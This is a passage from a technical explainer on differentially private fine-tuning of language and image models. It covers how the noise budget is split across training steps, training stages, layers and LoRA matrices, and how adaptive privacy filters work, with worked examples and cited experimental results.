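The task is to make Σ a_t/q_t as small as possible while Σ q_t stays at the total ρ. Moving a tiny charge x from step s to step t reduces the damage from step t by x·a_t/q_t² and increases the damage from step s by x·a_s/q_s². If these amounts differ, moving charge one way or the other reduces the total. At the best split, a_t/q_t² must therefore be the same at every step, which means that q_t is proportional to √a_t:

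q_t = ρ · √a_t / Σ √a_s.

The damage is then (Σ √a_t)²/ρ. An even split over T steps gives T · Σ a_t/ρ.

For a four-step example, suppose the second update leaves existing errors unchanged, while the third and fourth each halve them. Noise from steps 1 and 2 ends up at a quarter of its original size and noise from step 3 at half, while noise from step 4 keeps its full size. Squaring these and scaling the smallest to 1 gives a = 1, 1, 4, 16. With ρ = 0.5, the two splits compare as follows:

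| Step | a | Even split: q | Damage a/q | Square-root split: q | σ² | Damage a/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.0625 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.0625 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.125 | 32 | 0.125 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 128 | 0.25 | 2 | 64 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 176 | 0.5 | | 128 |

The square-root split is the uneven schedule from the earlier accounting example, with noise variances of 8, 8, 4 and 2. It reduces the total damage by 27 per cent with the same privacy guarantee, because the damage increases in the first two steps but falls by more in the last.

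It is easy to overcorrect. Making the charges proportional to a_t, so that step 4 gets 16 times the charge of step 1, gives a damage of 176, the same as the even split. Reversing the square-root schedule, so that the first step has the least noise, gives 332. Misjudging which steps matter can therefore be much worse than keeping the noise constant.

Random batches increase the privacy penalty for uneven noise. If each row of the table stands for a long phase of training, then under the approximate formula for random batches, the square-root schedule uses slightly more of the privacy budget than the even one. Cutting every charge by about 4 per cent brings it back to the same budget but raises the damage from 128 to about 134, so most of the gain remains at these noise levels. With less noise per step, the penalty would be larger and the best schedule flatter.

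The law predates the 2026 paper. *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* (Hong, Wang and Zhou, 2022) proved the same minimisation and noted that the advantage over an even split grows with the variance of √a_t. If the steps all matter about equally, there is little to gain. The law also does not account for leakage from the finished model, which depends on both the noise and how later updates damp a record's influence.

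### Experiments on small models

Outside the simplified case, the noise changes the path that training takes, so later updates don't multiply errors by fixed factors. Biccari and Song therefore search for a schedule by simulation. Their program runs the noisy training many times on public data and works backwards through each run to find how the final error depends on each step's noise. It then scales each step's share of the privacy budget up or down and rescales all the shares to fit the total. Training on the private data begins only after the schedule is fixed.

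They tested the result on four tasks, with ten random seeds for each task and budget. The budget ρ was 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for the first three tasks and 0.25 or 0.5 for the last. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small images of clothing.

| Task | Weights trained | Steps | Tracking error compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tabular data | 64 | 60 | 1.04% to 1.78% lower |
| Fashion-MNIST, constant learning rate | 6,634 | 45 | Less than 0.02% different |
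| Fashion-MNIST, learning rate raised partway | 6,634 | 45 | About 27% lower |
| Small output head on frozen image features | 86 | 120 | 4.32% lower at ρ = 0.25, 7.72% at ρ = 0.5 |

The only large gain came from the run whose learning rate rose from 0.02 to 0.075 after 25 of its 45 steps. A simpler rule, which gives each step a share of the privacy budget proportional to its learning rate, did equally well there, reducing the error by 27.47 per cent compared with 27.45 per cent for the full search. This follows from the square-root law, because √a_t is proportional to η_t if later damping is ignored. With the two learning rates, the formulas above predict a reduction of 27.4 per cent. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the jump in the learning rate, which a designer knows in advance.

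Many fine-tuning runs do the opposite and lower the learning rate towards zero. The same rule would then put less noise in the early steps and more in the late ones, unless later updates damp the early noise enough to reverse this. The optimised schedules also varied in direction. The search allocated more of the budget to late steps on the tabular data and to early steps on the small output head, even though both tasks had a constant learning rate.

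The full search did best on the output head. At ρ = 0.5, it beat a schedule that multiplies the privacy budget by a constant factor from one step to the next, with the factor tuned on public data, by 3.32 per cent. It also beat the square-root law, calculated along the noiseless path, by an average of 5.07 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the seed with the largest gain at that budget, the simplified calculation predicted that the search's schedule would cause 43.5 per cent more damage than the law's, but it caused 31.65 per cent less in noisy training on the same public data. The law can therefore fail when noise pushes training far from its noiseless path.

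A smaller tracking error need not improve predictions, but it did in the run with the raised learning rate. At ρ = 0.25, test accuracy rose from 68.61 to 69.43 per cent, and across the three budgets the optimised schedule closed about a third of the gap to training without noise. A schedule that followed the learning rate gave nearly the same accuracy.

These models are very small. The largest has about a twentieth as many trainable weights as the rank-16 LoRA update described earlier for a single matrix. Biccari and Song also added up the privacy loss from each step without the reduction that random batches provide, so their accounting leaves out the extra privacy loss caused by uneven noise. They did not measure leakage, so the experiments give no evidence on whether the optimised schedules change what a model memorises.

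### Earlier schedules

The first uneven schedules came from the observation that gradients shrink as training converges, so noise of constant size eventually obscures them. According to Hong and colleagues, an early method by Lee and Kifer reduced the noise whenever the loss stopped falling. This uses little of the privacy budget while progress is easy and more when training requires accurate gradients. However, checking the loss uses the private data, so the check also uses some of the budget. RLDP, a later method, also makes its choices during fine-tuning, by learning a policy for setting the noise and clipping.

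Yu and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem by deciding beforehand how the noise would decline, either smoothly by a constant factor or in occasional drops. Their accounting ignored random batches, which is why their method did so badly in the comparison on handwritten digits described earlier.

Hong and colleagues used the shape of the loss to derive how fast the noise should decline. They assume that the gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). Each step of plain gradient descent then multiplies the excess loss by at most γ = 1 − 1/κ, where κ is large if the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Noise from step t fades at the same rate, so its effect on their bound is proportional to γ^(T−t). By the square-root law, the noise variance should then be multiplied by √γ at each step. With κ = 100, the variance falls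 by half a per cent per step, reaching 22 per cent of its starting value after 300 steps. By the formulas above, this reduces noise damage by about 15 per cent.

Their main theorem removes a factor of ln N, where N is the number of records, from the upper bound on the excess loss. For the 33,508 Enron emails that Hu and colleagues used for fine-tuning, ln N is about 10.4. This doesn't predict a tenfold improvement, because such a bound leaves out constants and describes the worst case.

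Momentum weakens the case for declining noise. An optimiser with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so it spreads the noise from any one step over many updates. Hong and colleagues found that this evens out the influence of different steps. In short runs, their bound even favours noise that increases over time. With a typical momentum of 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a run is short under their formula if it has up to about 230 steps. Adam, which is commonly used to fine-tune language models, also uses momentum, but their analysis covers only a simpler optimiser.

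Du, Li and colleagues did not try to derive the best schedule. For the growing μ_t (that is, 1/σ_t) described earlier, they chose the ratio between the last and first values by trying several. They also tried shrinking the clipping norm by a constant factor per step:

C_t = C_0 · k^(−t/T), with k ≥ 1.

Growing μ_t shifts more of the privacy budget to later steps. Shrinking C_t while σ_t stays constant reduces the absolute noise, which has standard deviation σ_t C_t, but leaves the budget evenly split across steps. Most of the improvement in the table below comes from shrinking C_t. The table gives test accuracies in per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on film reviews that a small network classifies by sentiment (IMDB).

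| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | IMDB, ε = 0.5 | IMDB, ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise and clipping | 91.18 | 63.62 | 78.60 |
| Growing μ_t | 91.67 | 64.92 | 78.56 |
| Shrinking clipping norm, even charges | 93.95 | 65.44 | 79.42 |
| Both | 94.35 | 65.63 | 79.61 |

On a dataset of names, the order was reversed at ε = 4 and ε = 8, with growing μ_t helping more. Some of the smaller gains may come from searching over eight values for each of the two ratios. Part of the benefit from clipping could also be explained by a lower effective learning rate, because if nearly every gradient is longer than C_t, halving C_t halves both the update and its noise, just as halving the learning rate would.

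The theory in the same paper doesn't support combining a shrinking clipping norm with a growing μ_t. For a given sequence of clipping norms, Du, Li and colleagues calculate that μ_t should be proportional to √C_t, so it should fall as the clipping norm shrinks. The square-root law gives the same result if nothing else changes, because a_t contains C_t² and the charge should therefore be proportional to C_t. However, they assume that noise is equally harmful at every step, which leaves out the damping of early noise that would justify a growing μ_t. They call this assumption very simplified and recommend choosing schedules by experiment.

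### Splitting the budget between stages

Fine-tuning often has several stages that use the private data for different purposes, and each needs a share of the budget. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small share to choose which layers of a language model to train. A commercial model first writes a pool of sample texts from a generic prompt such as "write a movie review", which reveals nothing about the private records. Each private record then counts as a vote for the sample most similar to it, and the program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts. It keeps the samples with the most votes and labels them by a second noisy vote. Comparing layers on these labelled samples uses no more of the budget, because the votes that selected and labelled them already include noise. The rest of the budget goes to training the chosen layers on the real records.

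The voting stage gets ε = 0.3 by default, whether the total is 1, 5 or 10, so its share ranges from 30 per cent down to 3 per cent. The team kept the total at 5, varied the voting stage's ε, and measured how accurately a RoBERTa model judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

| ε for the voting stage | MNLI | QQP | MNLI with LoRA | QQP with LoRA |
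|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| 0.3 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.9 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| 1.0 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 79.4 |

The exact share seems to matter little, although Sha and colleagues conclude that an intermediate share works best. Results within each column differ by at most 1.1 percentage points, and in two columns they fall and then rise again.

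How the stages are added up may matter more. Sha and colleagues add the two ε values, which is basic composition. If both stages behave like Gaussian releases, at δ = 10^−5 the voting stage has μ of about 0.09 and the training stage, with ε = 4.7, has μ of about 1.06. Adding the squares of the μ values gives a total ε of about 4.72 instead of 5. The voting stage then adds only about 0.02 to ε, so training could use less noise within the same budget.

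The budget can also be split between stages that train different weights. A pre-trained model often gets a new output head, the final layer that turns its internal features into an answer. The head starts with random weights, while the layers below already hold useful features. Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, train the head alone for some epochs and then the whole model. If the noise level and number of steps are fixed, the total privacy loss is the same wherever the switch comes, so the switching point determines how much of the budget each stage gets.

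They explain the trade-off with a simplified model of two linear layers. After training only the head for a time t, the expected loss is at most

L_0 e^(−t) + (E + kσ²)(1 − e^(−t)),

where L_0 is the starting loss, E is the lowest loss possible with the frozen features, k is the number of weights in the head, and σ here is the size of the noise itself. The starting loss fades quickly, and the noise adds only kσ² because it enters only k weights. But the bound never falls below E, however long the head trains. Training the whole model can improve the features and so lower E, at the price of adding noise to every weight.

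The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for ten epochs and varied how many of these trained only the head. Without noise, accuracy was highest when every epoch trained the whole model. With noise, training only the head for all ten epochs gave higher accuracy than training the whole model for all ten, and a mixture of the two gave the highest. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) likewise found that dividing the budget between the two stages worked better than giving it all to either one. The head's share of the steps could shrink as ε grew, because the head needs fewer steps to train when there is less noise. Both sets of experiments used image models, so the best point to switch between stages in a language model remains an open question.

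### Noise in embeddings and correlated noise

*An epoch-weighted privacy budget allocation framework for fine-tuning large language models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EW-FT, a method for language models that varies the noise between epochs but does not use DP-SGD. It adds noise to the hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text as the model processes it. Small networks called autoencoders first compress the embeddings, so there are fewer numbers to protect. EW-FT adds less noise in epochs when the model is more sensitive to it, and the team holds that this sensitivity increases as training progresses.

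The guarantee is local differential privacy, which limits how well an observer of a single record's noisy embedding can tell which of any two possible records produced it. DP-SGD instead limits the effect of one record on the trained model, so an ε of 8 means different things in the two settings. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on three tasks at the same level of privacy. This supports uneven noise in their setting but doesn't establish that the same schedule would help DP-SGD.

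Another approach keeps DP-SGD's clipped gradients but correlates the noise across steps. The program can subtract part of one step's noise at the next step, so that the errors partly cancel in the weights. Suppose a run has two steps, and the program adds z_1 at the first and z_2 − ½z_1 at the second, where z_1 and z_2 are independent with variance 1. With a constant learning rate and no damping, the final weights depend on the sum of the noise, ½z_1 + z_2, which has variance 1.25, compared with 2 if the program added z_1 and z_2 independently.

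The attacker can exploit the same pattern by adding half of the first noisy sum to the second, which removes z_1 and leaves half of the first gradient behind. A record used at step 1 therefore leaves evidence in two places. Keeping its privacy guarantee requires 25 per cent more noise variance at both steps, which raises the variance in the final weights to about 1.56, still well below 2. If the same record may take part in both steps, however, its two contributions can reinforce each other, and the extra noise needed slightly outweighs the gain. Correlated noise therefore needs its own privacy accounting that includes how often each record returns, because adding up the privacy losses of the separate steps would understate the total.

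## Uneven noise across layers

A program can vary the noise across layers within a step, as well as from step to step. An email affects all layers in the same step, so their noisy gradients form one joint release. How much the noise can differ between layers under the privacy guarantee depends on whether the program clips each layer's gradient separately or clips the whole gradient once.

### The joint-release rule

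Suppose the program clips the gradient in layer l to a norm of C_l and adds noise with standard deviation s_l to that layer. Now divide each layer's noisy sum by its s_l. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and removing an email moves layer l by at most C_l/s_l. The layers hold different weights, so these shifts are at right angles and combine by Pythagoras:

μ² = Σ (C_l/s_l)².

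Multiplying each layer by its s_l recovers the original release without using the private data, so μ stays the same. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, used this rescaling so that a privacy accountant could treat many groups with different noise as a single Gaussian release.

If each of 24 layers has noise of σ times its own clipping norm, each adds 1/σ² to μ², so μ = √24/σ, or about 4.9/σ. *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that a designer with L such layers must enter σ/√L into the accountant instead of σ. With 24 layers, entering σ would understate μ by a factor of 4.9.

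Adding the layers' budgets linearly overstates the privacy loss. With σ = 4.9 and a single step that uses every record, each layer on its own satisfies ε = 0.74 at δ = 10^−5, so the 24 layers add up to ε = 17.8 with a total δ of 2.4 × 10^−4. The joint release has μ = 1, which gives ε = 4.38 at δ = 10^−5. The linear sum is a valid upper bound, but a program that relied on it would add far more noise than the budget requires.

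With random batches, the program must combine the layers before it accounts for the sampling. Treating 24 layers as 24 separately sampled steps would wrongly assume a fresh draw of emails for each layer. For a joint μ of 1 and a sampling probability p, the approximate formula for random batches gives a privacy loss of 1.31p for the step, while 24 separate draws would give only 1.01p. Once the layers are combined correctly, their noise levels affect the result only through the joint μ, so uneven noise across layers avoids the extra privacy loss that random batches cause when noise is uneven across steps.

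### One clip over all layers

Standard DP-SGD clips the whole gradient once, to a total length of C, and sets no limit for any single layer. An email's entire gradient may therefore lie in the layer with the least noise, and the guarantee has to cover that case:

μ = C / (smallest s_l).

With two layers and C = 1, noise of 2 in both layers gives μ = 0.5. Noise of 1 in the lower layer and 3 in the upper has the same average but gives μ = 1. The table shows how far three possible emails move the release, in standard deviations of the noise.

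| Clipped gradient (lower, upper) | Noise 2 and 2 | Noise 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The uneven noise protects the third email better and the other two worse. The guarantee has to hold for every possible email, so the extra noise in the upper layer doesn't improve it. With a single clip, any noise above the level of the least noisy layer harms the model without lowering the certified μ.

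### Valid ways to favour a layer

If each layer has its own clipping norm, the program can add less noise to one layer by adding more to another, without changing μ. Suppose each of the two layers has a clipping norm of 0.707, so that the whole gradient still has a length of at most 1. Noise of 2 in both layers again gives μ = 0.5. The program can reduce the noise in the lower layer to 1.5 if it raises the noise in the upper layer to 4.24. It can't go below 1.41 in the lower layer, because at that level the lower layer alone uses the whole budget.

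A designer can also keep the noise equal and change the clipping norms. With noise of 2 in both layers, clipping norms of 0.9 for the lower layer and 0.436 for the upper layer still give μ = 0.5. Clipping then removes less of the lower layer's gradient and more of the upper layer's.

Scaling each layer's noise to its clipping norm helps when some layers have much shorter gradients than others. If a layer's gradients are never longer than 0.1, lowering its clipping norm from 0.7 to 0.1 leaves them unchanged and allows seven times less noise at the same charge. McMahan and colleagues give two formulas for the noise s_l in a layer with clipping norm C_l, where z = 1/μ is the noise multiplier for the whole step. The formula s_l = z√G · C_l, with G the number of layers, gives every layer an equal share of the step charge. The formula s_l = z√(D/d_l) · C_l gives a layer with d_l of the model's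 D weights a share of d_l/D.

A single clip can also favour a layer if the program rescales the gradient first. The program divides each layer's gradient by a fixed weight, clips the result once, adds equal noise and multiplies each layer by its weight. In the two-layer example, weights of 1 and 3, a clipping norm of 0.5 and noise of 1 give μ = 0.5. After the final multiplication, the noise is 1 in the lower layer and 3 in the upper, the same levels that gave μ = 1 without rescaling.

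Ordinary clipping shrinks the toy email's gradient from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) before noise is added, while this method shrinks it to (0.46, 0.61). The lower layer's signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.46 because its noise falls proportionally more than its signal. The upper layer's ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

Rescaling and then clipping once can also give a lower μ than clipping separately with the same noise. McMahan and colleagues describe records with two vectors, one up to length 1 and the other up to length 100, where one of the two is always zero. Separate clips have to allow for both vectors reaching their limits at once, which makes μ √2 times as high.

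As with noise schedules, choosing the norms, weights or noise levels from the private data uses some of the privacy budget. ANADP, RLDP and LM-DP-SGD all choose the split this way, so their privacy accounting has to include that use.

### Choosing each layer's share

The joint-release rule determines which splits are allowed, but the best split depends on how noise in each layer harms the model. If the aim is to minimise the total noise over all weights, to which layer l contributes d_l · s_l², the square-root law for steps also applies to layers. Each layer's share of the charge should then be proportional to C_l√d_l.

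*Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this split and compares it with four others. The table applies the paper's formulas to a small layer with 10,000 weights and a clipping norm of 1, and a large layer with a million weights and a clipping norm of 2. Every row has the same joint privacy guarantee.

| Rule | Share proportional to | Small layer's share |
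|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in all layers | C_l² | 20% |
| Noise proportional to the clipping norm | The same for every layer | 50% |
| Adjustment for the number of weights | d_l | 1% |
| Least total noise | C_l√d_l | 4.8% |
| Least noise relative to the clipping norm | √d_l | 9.1% |

Tan and colleagues recommend the last rule. It gives large layers more of the budget, since their noise is spread over more weights, but limits their share so that small layers don't get too much noise. They tested it on small image classifiers at ε = 3, and it generally did at least as well as the other layer-wise rules. With equal clipping norms for all layers, it reached 98.34 per cent on handwritten digits, against 98.24 for a single clip with equal noise. It did worse than the single clip on clothing images, by 86.23 to 86.41, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by 58.35 to 59.30.

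The rule did beat the single clip on clothing images, by 86.81 to 86.41, when the team set each layer's clipping norm from that layer's median gradient length. But they calculated those medians from the training data without accounting for the privacy loss, and they acknowledge that this version has no formal guarantee.

A single clip is hard to improve on because it divides the budget separately for each record. Tan and colleagues point out that, with equal noise, each layer's share is proportional to the squared length of the record's gradient in that layer. For the toy email whose gradient clips to (0.6, 0.8), the lower layer accounts for 36 per cent of the budget used and the upper layer for 64 per cent. The proportions differ for other emails. Fixed norms for each layer don't adjust to these differences, and they clip a layer's gradient even when the other layers leave most of the budget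 unused.

### Group-wise clipping for speed and memory

Researchers clip the layers of large models separately partly to save memory or computation. Training computes gradients from the top layer down. Clipping a record's whole gradient at once requires its norm, which is known only after the bottom layer's gradient is computed, so the program must either store every record's gradient or repeat part of the calculation. If it clips each layer separately, the program can clip and sum that layer's gradients as soon as it computes them.

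In *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) built a version of group-wise clipping that used no more memory than ordinary training and came within 15 per cent of its speed when fine-tuning GPT-2. But fixed clipping norms reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on sentiment classification of film reviews (SST-2) with RoBERTa-base. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

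| Clipping method | CIFAR-10, ε = 3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | SST-2, ε = 3 | SST-2, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip, fixed | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| Single clip, adaptive | – | – | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Per layer, fixed | 60.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Per layer, adaptive | 63.7 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 92.4 |

They attribute the loss to shifts in gradient length during training. On CIFAR-10, gradients were short in all layers at first, then grew long in the layers near the input. Norms that suit the start of training therefore distort the balance between layers later.

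The adaptive version lets each layer's norm follow a chosen quantile of its gradient lengths, such as the median. At every step the program counts how many gradients in a layer were short enough to escape clipping, adds noise to the count and moves the norm up or down accordingly. The noisy counts are part of the same joint release as the gradients, so they take up some of the step charge. With K layers and noise of standard deviation σ_b on each count, the noise multiplier for the gradients rises from σ to

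σ_new = (1/σ² − K/(4σ_b²))^(−1/2).

The 4 appears because a count can be centred so that each record changes it by half a unit either way. If the counts use 10 per cent of the charge, the gradients need 5.4 per cent more noise. If the counts use 1 per cent, the gradients need 0.5 per cent more.

He and colleagues also compared three ways of dividing the noise: the same noise in every layer, an equal share of the budget for every layer, and noise adjusted for the number of weights. All three gave similar accuracy on SST-2, with equal noise slightly more accurate. They used equal noise in all their experiments except those with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020.

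GPT-3 was too large for one processor, so its layers were split into consecutive blocks across 16 graphics processors. Each processor clipped the LoRA gradients for its own block to a norm of 10^−5, so the processors did not have to exchange gradient lengths for every record. Each block got an equal share of the budget, so its noise depended only on its own clipping norm and the number of blocks. By the joint-release rule, each of the 16 blocks needs noise of √16 · σ · C_l, four times what it would need on its own.

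The team fine-tuned the model for five epochs on SAMSum, a set of fewer than 15,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with a human-written summary.

| Model and clipping | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-xl, single clip | 6.8 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3, one clip per processor | 35.7 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 45.9 |

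GPT-3 fine-tuned at ε = 1 did better than GPT-2-xl fine-tuned without privacy. This shows that private fine-tuning worked at that scale, but not that clipping by processor improves accuracy, because the models also differ. GPT-3 scored 34.2 without fine-tuning when the prompt included four worked examples, so much of its advantage came from pre-training.

In *On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of groups, M, from one for the whole model to one for every weight matrix and bias vector. They limited each group's gradient to a norm of C/√M and added the same level of noise everywhere, so the total limit stayed at C and the privacy guarantee did not change. Their bound on convergence speed gets worse as M grows.

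At ε = 2, a small image transformer reached 82.58 per cent accuracy with a single clip on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. Its accuracy fell to 71.93 per cent with 75 layer groups and 63.24 per cent with 150. The drop was smaller in a larger image model, and often negligible in language models. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with human-written text, GPT-2 fine-tuned to write restaurant descriptions at ε = 3 scored 61.34 with a single clip and 60.76 with layer groups. GPT-2-large scored higher with layer groups (64.86) than with a single clip (64.18).

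Bu and colleagues prove that well-tuned separate clipping norms for each layer are not guaranteed to do at least as well as a single norm, even though they offer more choices, because they generally can't reproduce a single clip. Suppose two records have gradients (3, 4) and (3.5, 0) across two layers, and the single norm is 4. The single clip shortens the first gradient to (2.4, 3.2) and leaves the second unchanged. No norm for the first layer can cut 3 to 2.4 while leaving 3.5 unchanged.

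The experiments by He and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues compared accuracy, speed and memory at a fixed privacy guarantee, but did not measure leakage. The accuracy tests by Tan and colleagues also used a fixed guarantee. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the He and Bu studies as evidence that per-layer clipping preserves privacy comparably, but that claim can refer only to the certified guarantee.

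FlashDP combines the calculations for per-layer clipping to reduce memory traffic. It trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model at 90 per cent of the speed of non-private training. Its published algorithm clips the gradient of each of the L layers to C and adds noise with standard deviation σC to each, so the joint guarantee is correct only if the privacy accounting uses a noise multiplier of σ/√L.

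The practical case for separate clipping has weakened since 2022. Bu and colleagues reorganised the gradient calculation so that every grouping ran at nearly the same speed, which left lower memory use as the main advantage of separate clipping. Ullah, Aketi and Gupta (*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, 2026) reduce the memory needed to clip long texts by estimating each gradient's length from random samples. Their privacy analysis accounts for errors in these estimates. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on long texts, the model performed as well as with exact clipping, and training used much less memory and computation.

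### Splitting noise between LoRA matrices

Using LoRA requires choosing how to divide noise between the thin matrices B and A. The model uses only their product, so doubling B and halving A leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient for B and doubles the gradient for A. *PRISM* (2026) points out that the clipping in DP-SGD therefore depends on which of many equivalent pairs of matrices is used. The division of the budget between B and A can also depend on that choice.

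Equal noise on both matrices also has unequal effects on the model. If Z_B and Z_A are the noise in one update and η is the learning rate, the main noise terms in the product BA are

−η(B·Z_A + Z_B·A) + η²·Z_B·Z_A.

Noise on A reaches the model only after multiplication by B, so it does little harm while B is small. The last term is the product of two sources of noise. *PRISM* treats it as a defect of adding noise to both matrices, and *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) calculates its size. Doubling the noise multiplies the expected squared size of the first part by 4 and that of the last term by 16.

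Freezing A removes the last term. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) describes this version, where A keeps its random starting values and the program clips only B's gradient and adds noise to it. Standard DP-SGD accounting applies, and the whole privacy budget goes to B. Even within one matrix, equal noise in all directions may not suit the gradient. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) notes that language-model gradients are usually concentrated in a few directions, and that DP noise makes them less concentrated.

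Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, found a case where a common layer-wise rule fails badly. They combined the audio encoder of Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser, with TinyLlama, a small language model, and trained LoRA matrices in both. Training was federated, meaning each of 316 simulated devices trained on one speaker's recordings and sent only its weight changes to a server. The privacy guarantee therefore covered all of a speaker's recordings.

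The encoder held 73 per cent of the LoRA weights, but the changes to each of its matrices were about a tenth the size of those in the language model. Setting the squared clipping norms in proportion to the number of weights gave the encoder 73 per cent of the squared limit, far more than its small changes required. This left the language model with a clipping norm of about 0.52C for its much larger changes. All six layer-wise methods tested either made transcription far less accurate than a single clip did or caused training to collapse.

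Their solution gives the encoder 5 per cent of the squared clipping limit and the language model 95 per cent. This makes their clipping limits 0.224C and 0.975C, and the joint guarantee is the same as with a single clip. Transcription accuracy recovered to roughly the single-clip level, which Luque and colleagues regard as the ceiling for layer-wise methods.

They also claim that the split improves privacy. Relative to each part's own clipping norm, the noise is 4.47 times larger for the encoder than under a single clip, but only 2.6 per cent larger for the language model. The team argues that an attacker trying to reconstruct a speaker's voice from the updates would learn 4.47 times less about the encoder. That figure comes from the noise multiplier, so it describes a tighter limit on what the encoder can reveal rather than leakage measured in an attack.

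The limit is still loose at the noise level they used. With σ = 0.1, a single round that includes a speaker has a joint μ of 10, and the encoder's own μ is 2.24. A speaker takes part in about 12 of the 40 rounds, which can raise the encoder's μ to 7.7, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

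## Methods that choose the split from the private data

Some fine-tuning methods use the gradients of the private records to choose where to put the noise during training. This lets them adapt to what the model is learning, which a schedule fixed in advance can't do. But the choice can reveal something about the records.

Suppose a program normally adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, but switches to 1 whenever a gradient in the batch is longer than 10. Either noise level may be ample on its own, but if only one email in the dataset has a gradient that long, the noise level reveals whether the batch contains that email. With a million weights, each with its own noise draw, an observer can measure the noise level almost exactly.

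An adaptive split therefore has to pass two tests to keep its stated guarantee:

- **Noise test:** the noise must cover a record's combined effect on all layers, as the joint-release rule requires.
- **Information test:** the program may choose the split using only public information, the noisy outputs of earlier steps, or a separate private selection whose cost counts towards the total.

Raw gradients, gradient lengths and losses fail the information test, because a single record can change them.

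### Adapting to earlier noisy outputs

The composition rules described earlier assume that the designer fixes every noise level before training. Rogers and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) and introduced the privacy filter, a rule that stops a run before its total privacy loss passes a set limit, even if the loss at each step depends on what earlier steps released. A privacy odometer tracks the privacy loss of a run that has no preset limit. Their filters had constants too large for practical use. Feldman and Zrnic later built tighter filters from the quantities that a Rényi accountant tracks, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) extended these to a wider class of algorithms.

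Before each step, the filter of Whitehouse and colleagues adds the proposed charge to the charges so far and stops the run if the sum would exceed ρ. With a limit of 0.5, a program could spend 0.125 on each of the first two steps, find that the noisy gradients are mostly noise, and spend the remaining 0.25 on a single, more accurate step. The whole run still stays within the 0.5 limit, just as it would if the designer had fixed those charges in advance. For steps described only by their ε and δ, the filter gives the same total as advanced composition, including the constants.

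Adapting the split uses no extra privacy budget for Gaussian steps that use every record, because all ways of using the remaining budget have the same privacy profile. An attacker therefore gains nothing if the program chooses among them based on the first output.

This property does not hold for numerical accountants. The obvious filter, which calculates the exact profile of the steps taken so far and stops when that profile crosses the budget, can fail. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) proved this in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, and Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved it independently in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*.

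The counterexample of Tran and colleagues uses batches that include each record with probability 0.5. After a first step, the program continues either with two steps at σ = 0.5 or with one at σ = 10 and one at σ = 0.1. The step at σ = 0.1 makes a record's presence obvious whenever the batch includes it, which happens half the time. The two steps at σ = 0.5 each give weaker evidence, but the record has two chances to be included. Neither continuation is worse for privacy at every false-positive rate, so which one reveals more depends on the first output. Either continuation fits the budget if the designer fixes it in advance, but choosing between them based on the first output can exceed the budget.

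Regehr and colleagues show that the exact filter is safe for every budget only if all combinations of the permitted steps can be ranked from more to less private. Nearly all realistic choices of steps fail this condition. They also show that when the filter fails, the run still satisfies differential privacy, but with ε and δ larger by a factor that grows only as a power of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of steps.

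For DP-SGD, the simplest valid filter ignores the privacy benefit of random batches. Regehr and colleagues point out that a sampled Gaussian step has μ = 1/σ no matter how rarely it includes the record. In the earlier 300-step example, a filter based on μ would therefore count a total μ of 17.3 instead of about 0.23. Tran and colleagues regard Rényi accounting as the best current option for adaptive runs. They also construct a filter from the central limit theorem, but it understates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates.

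### Paying for a selection

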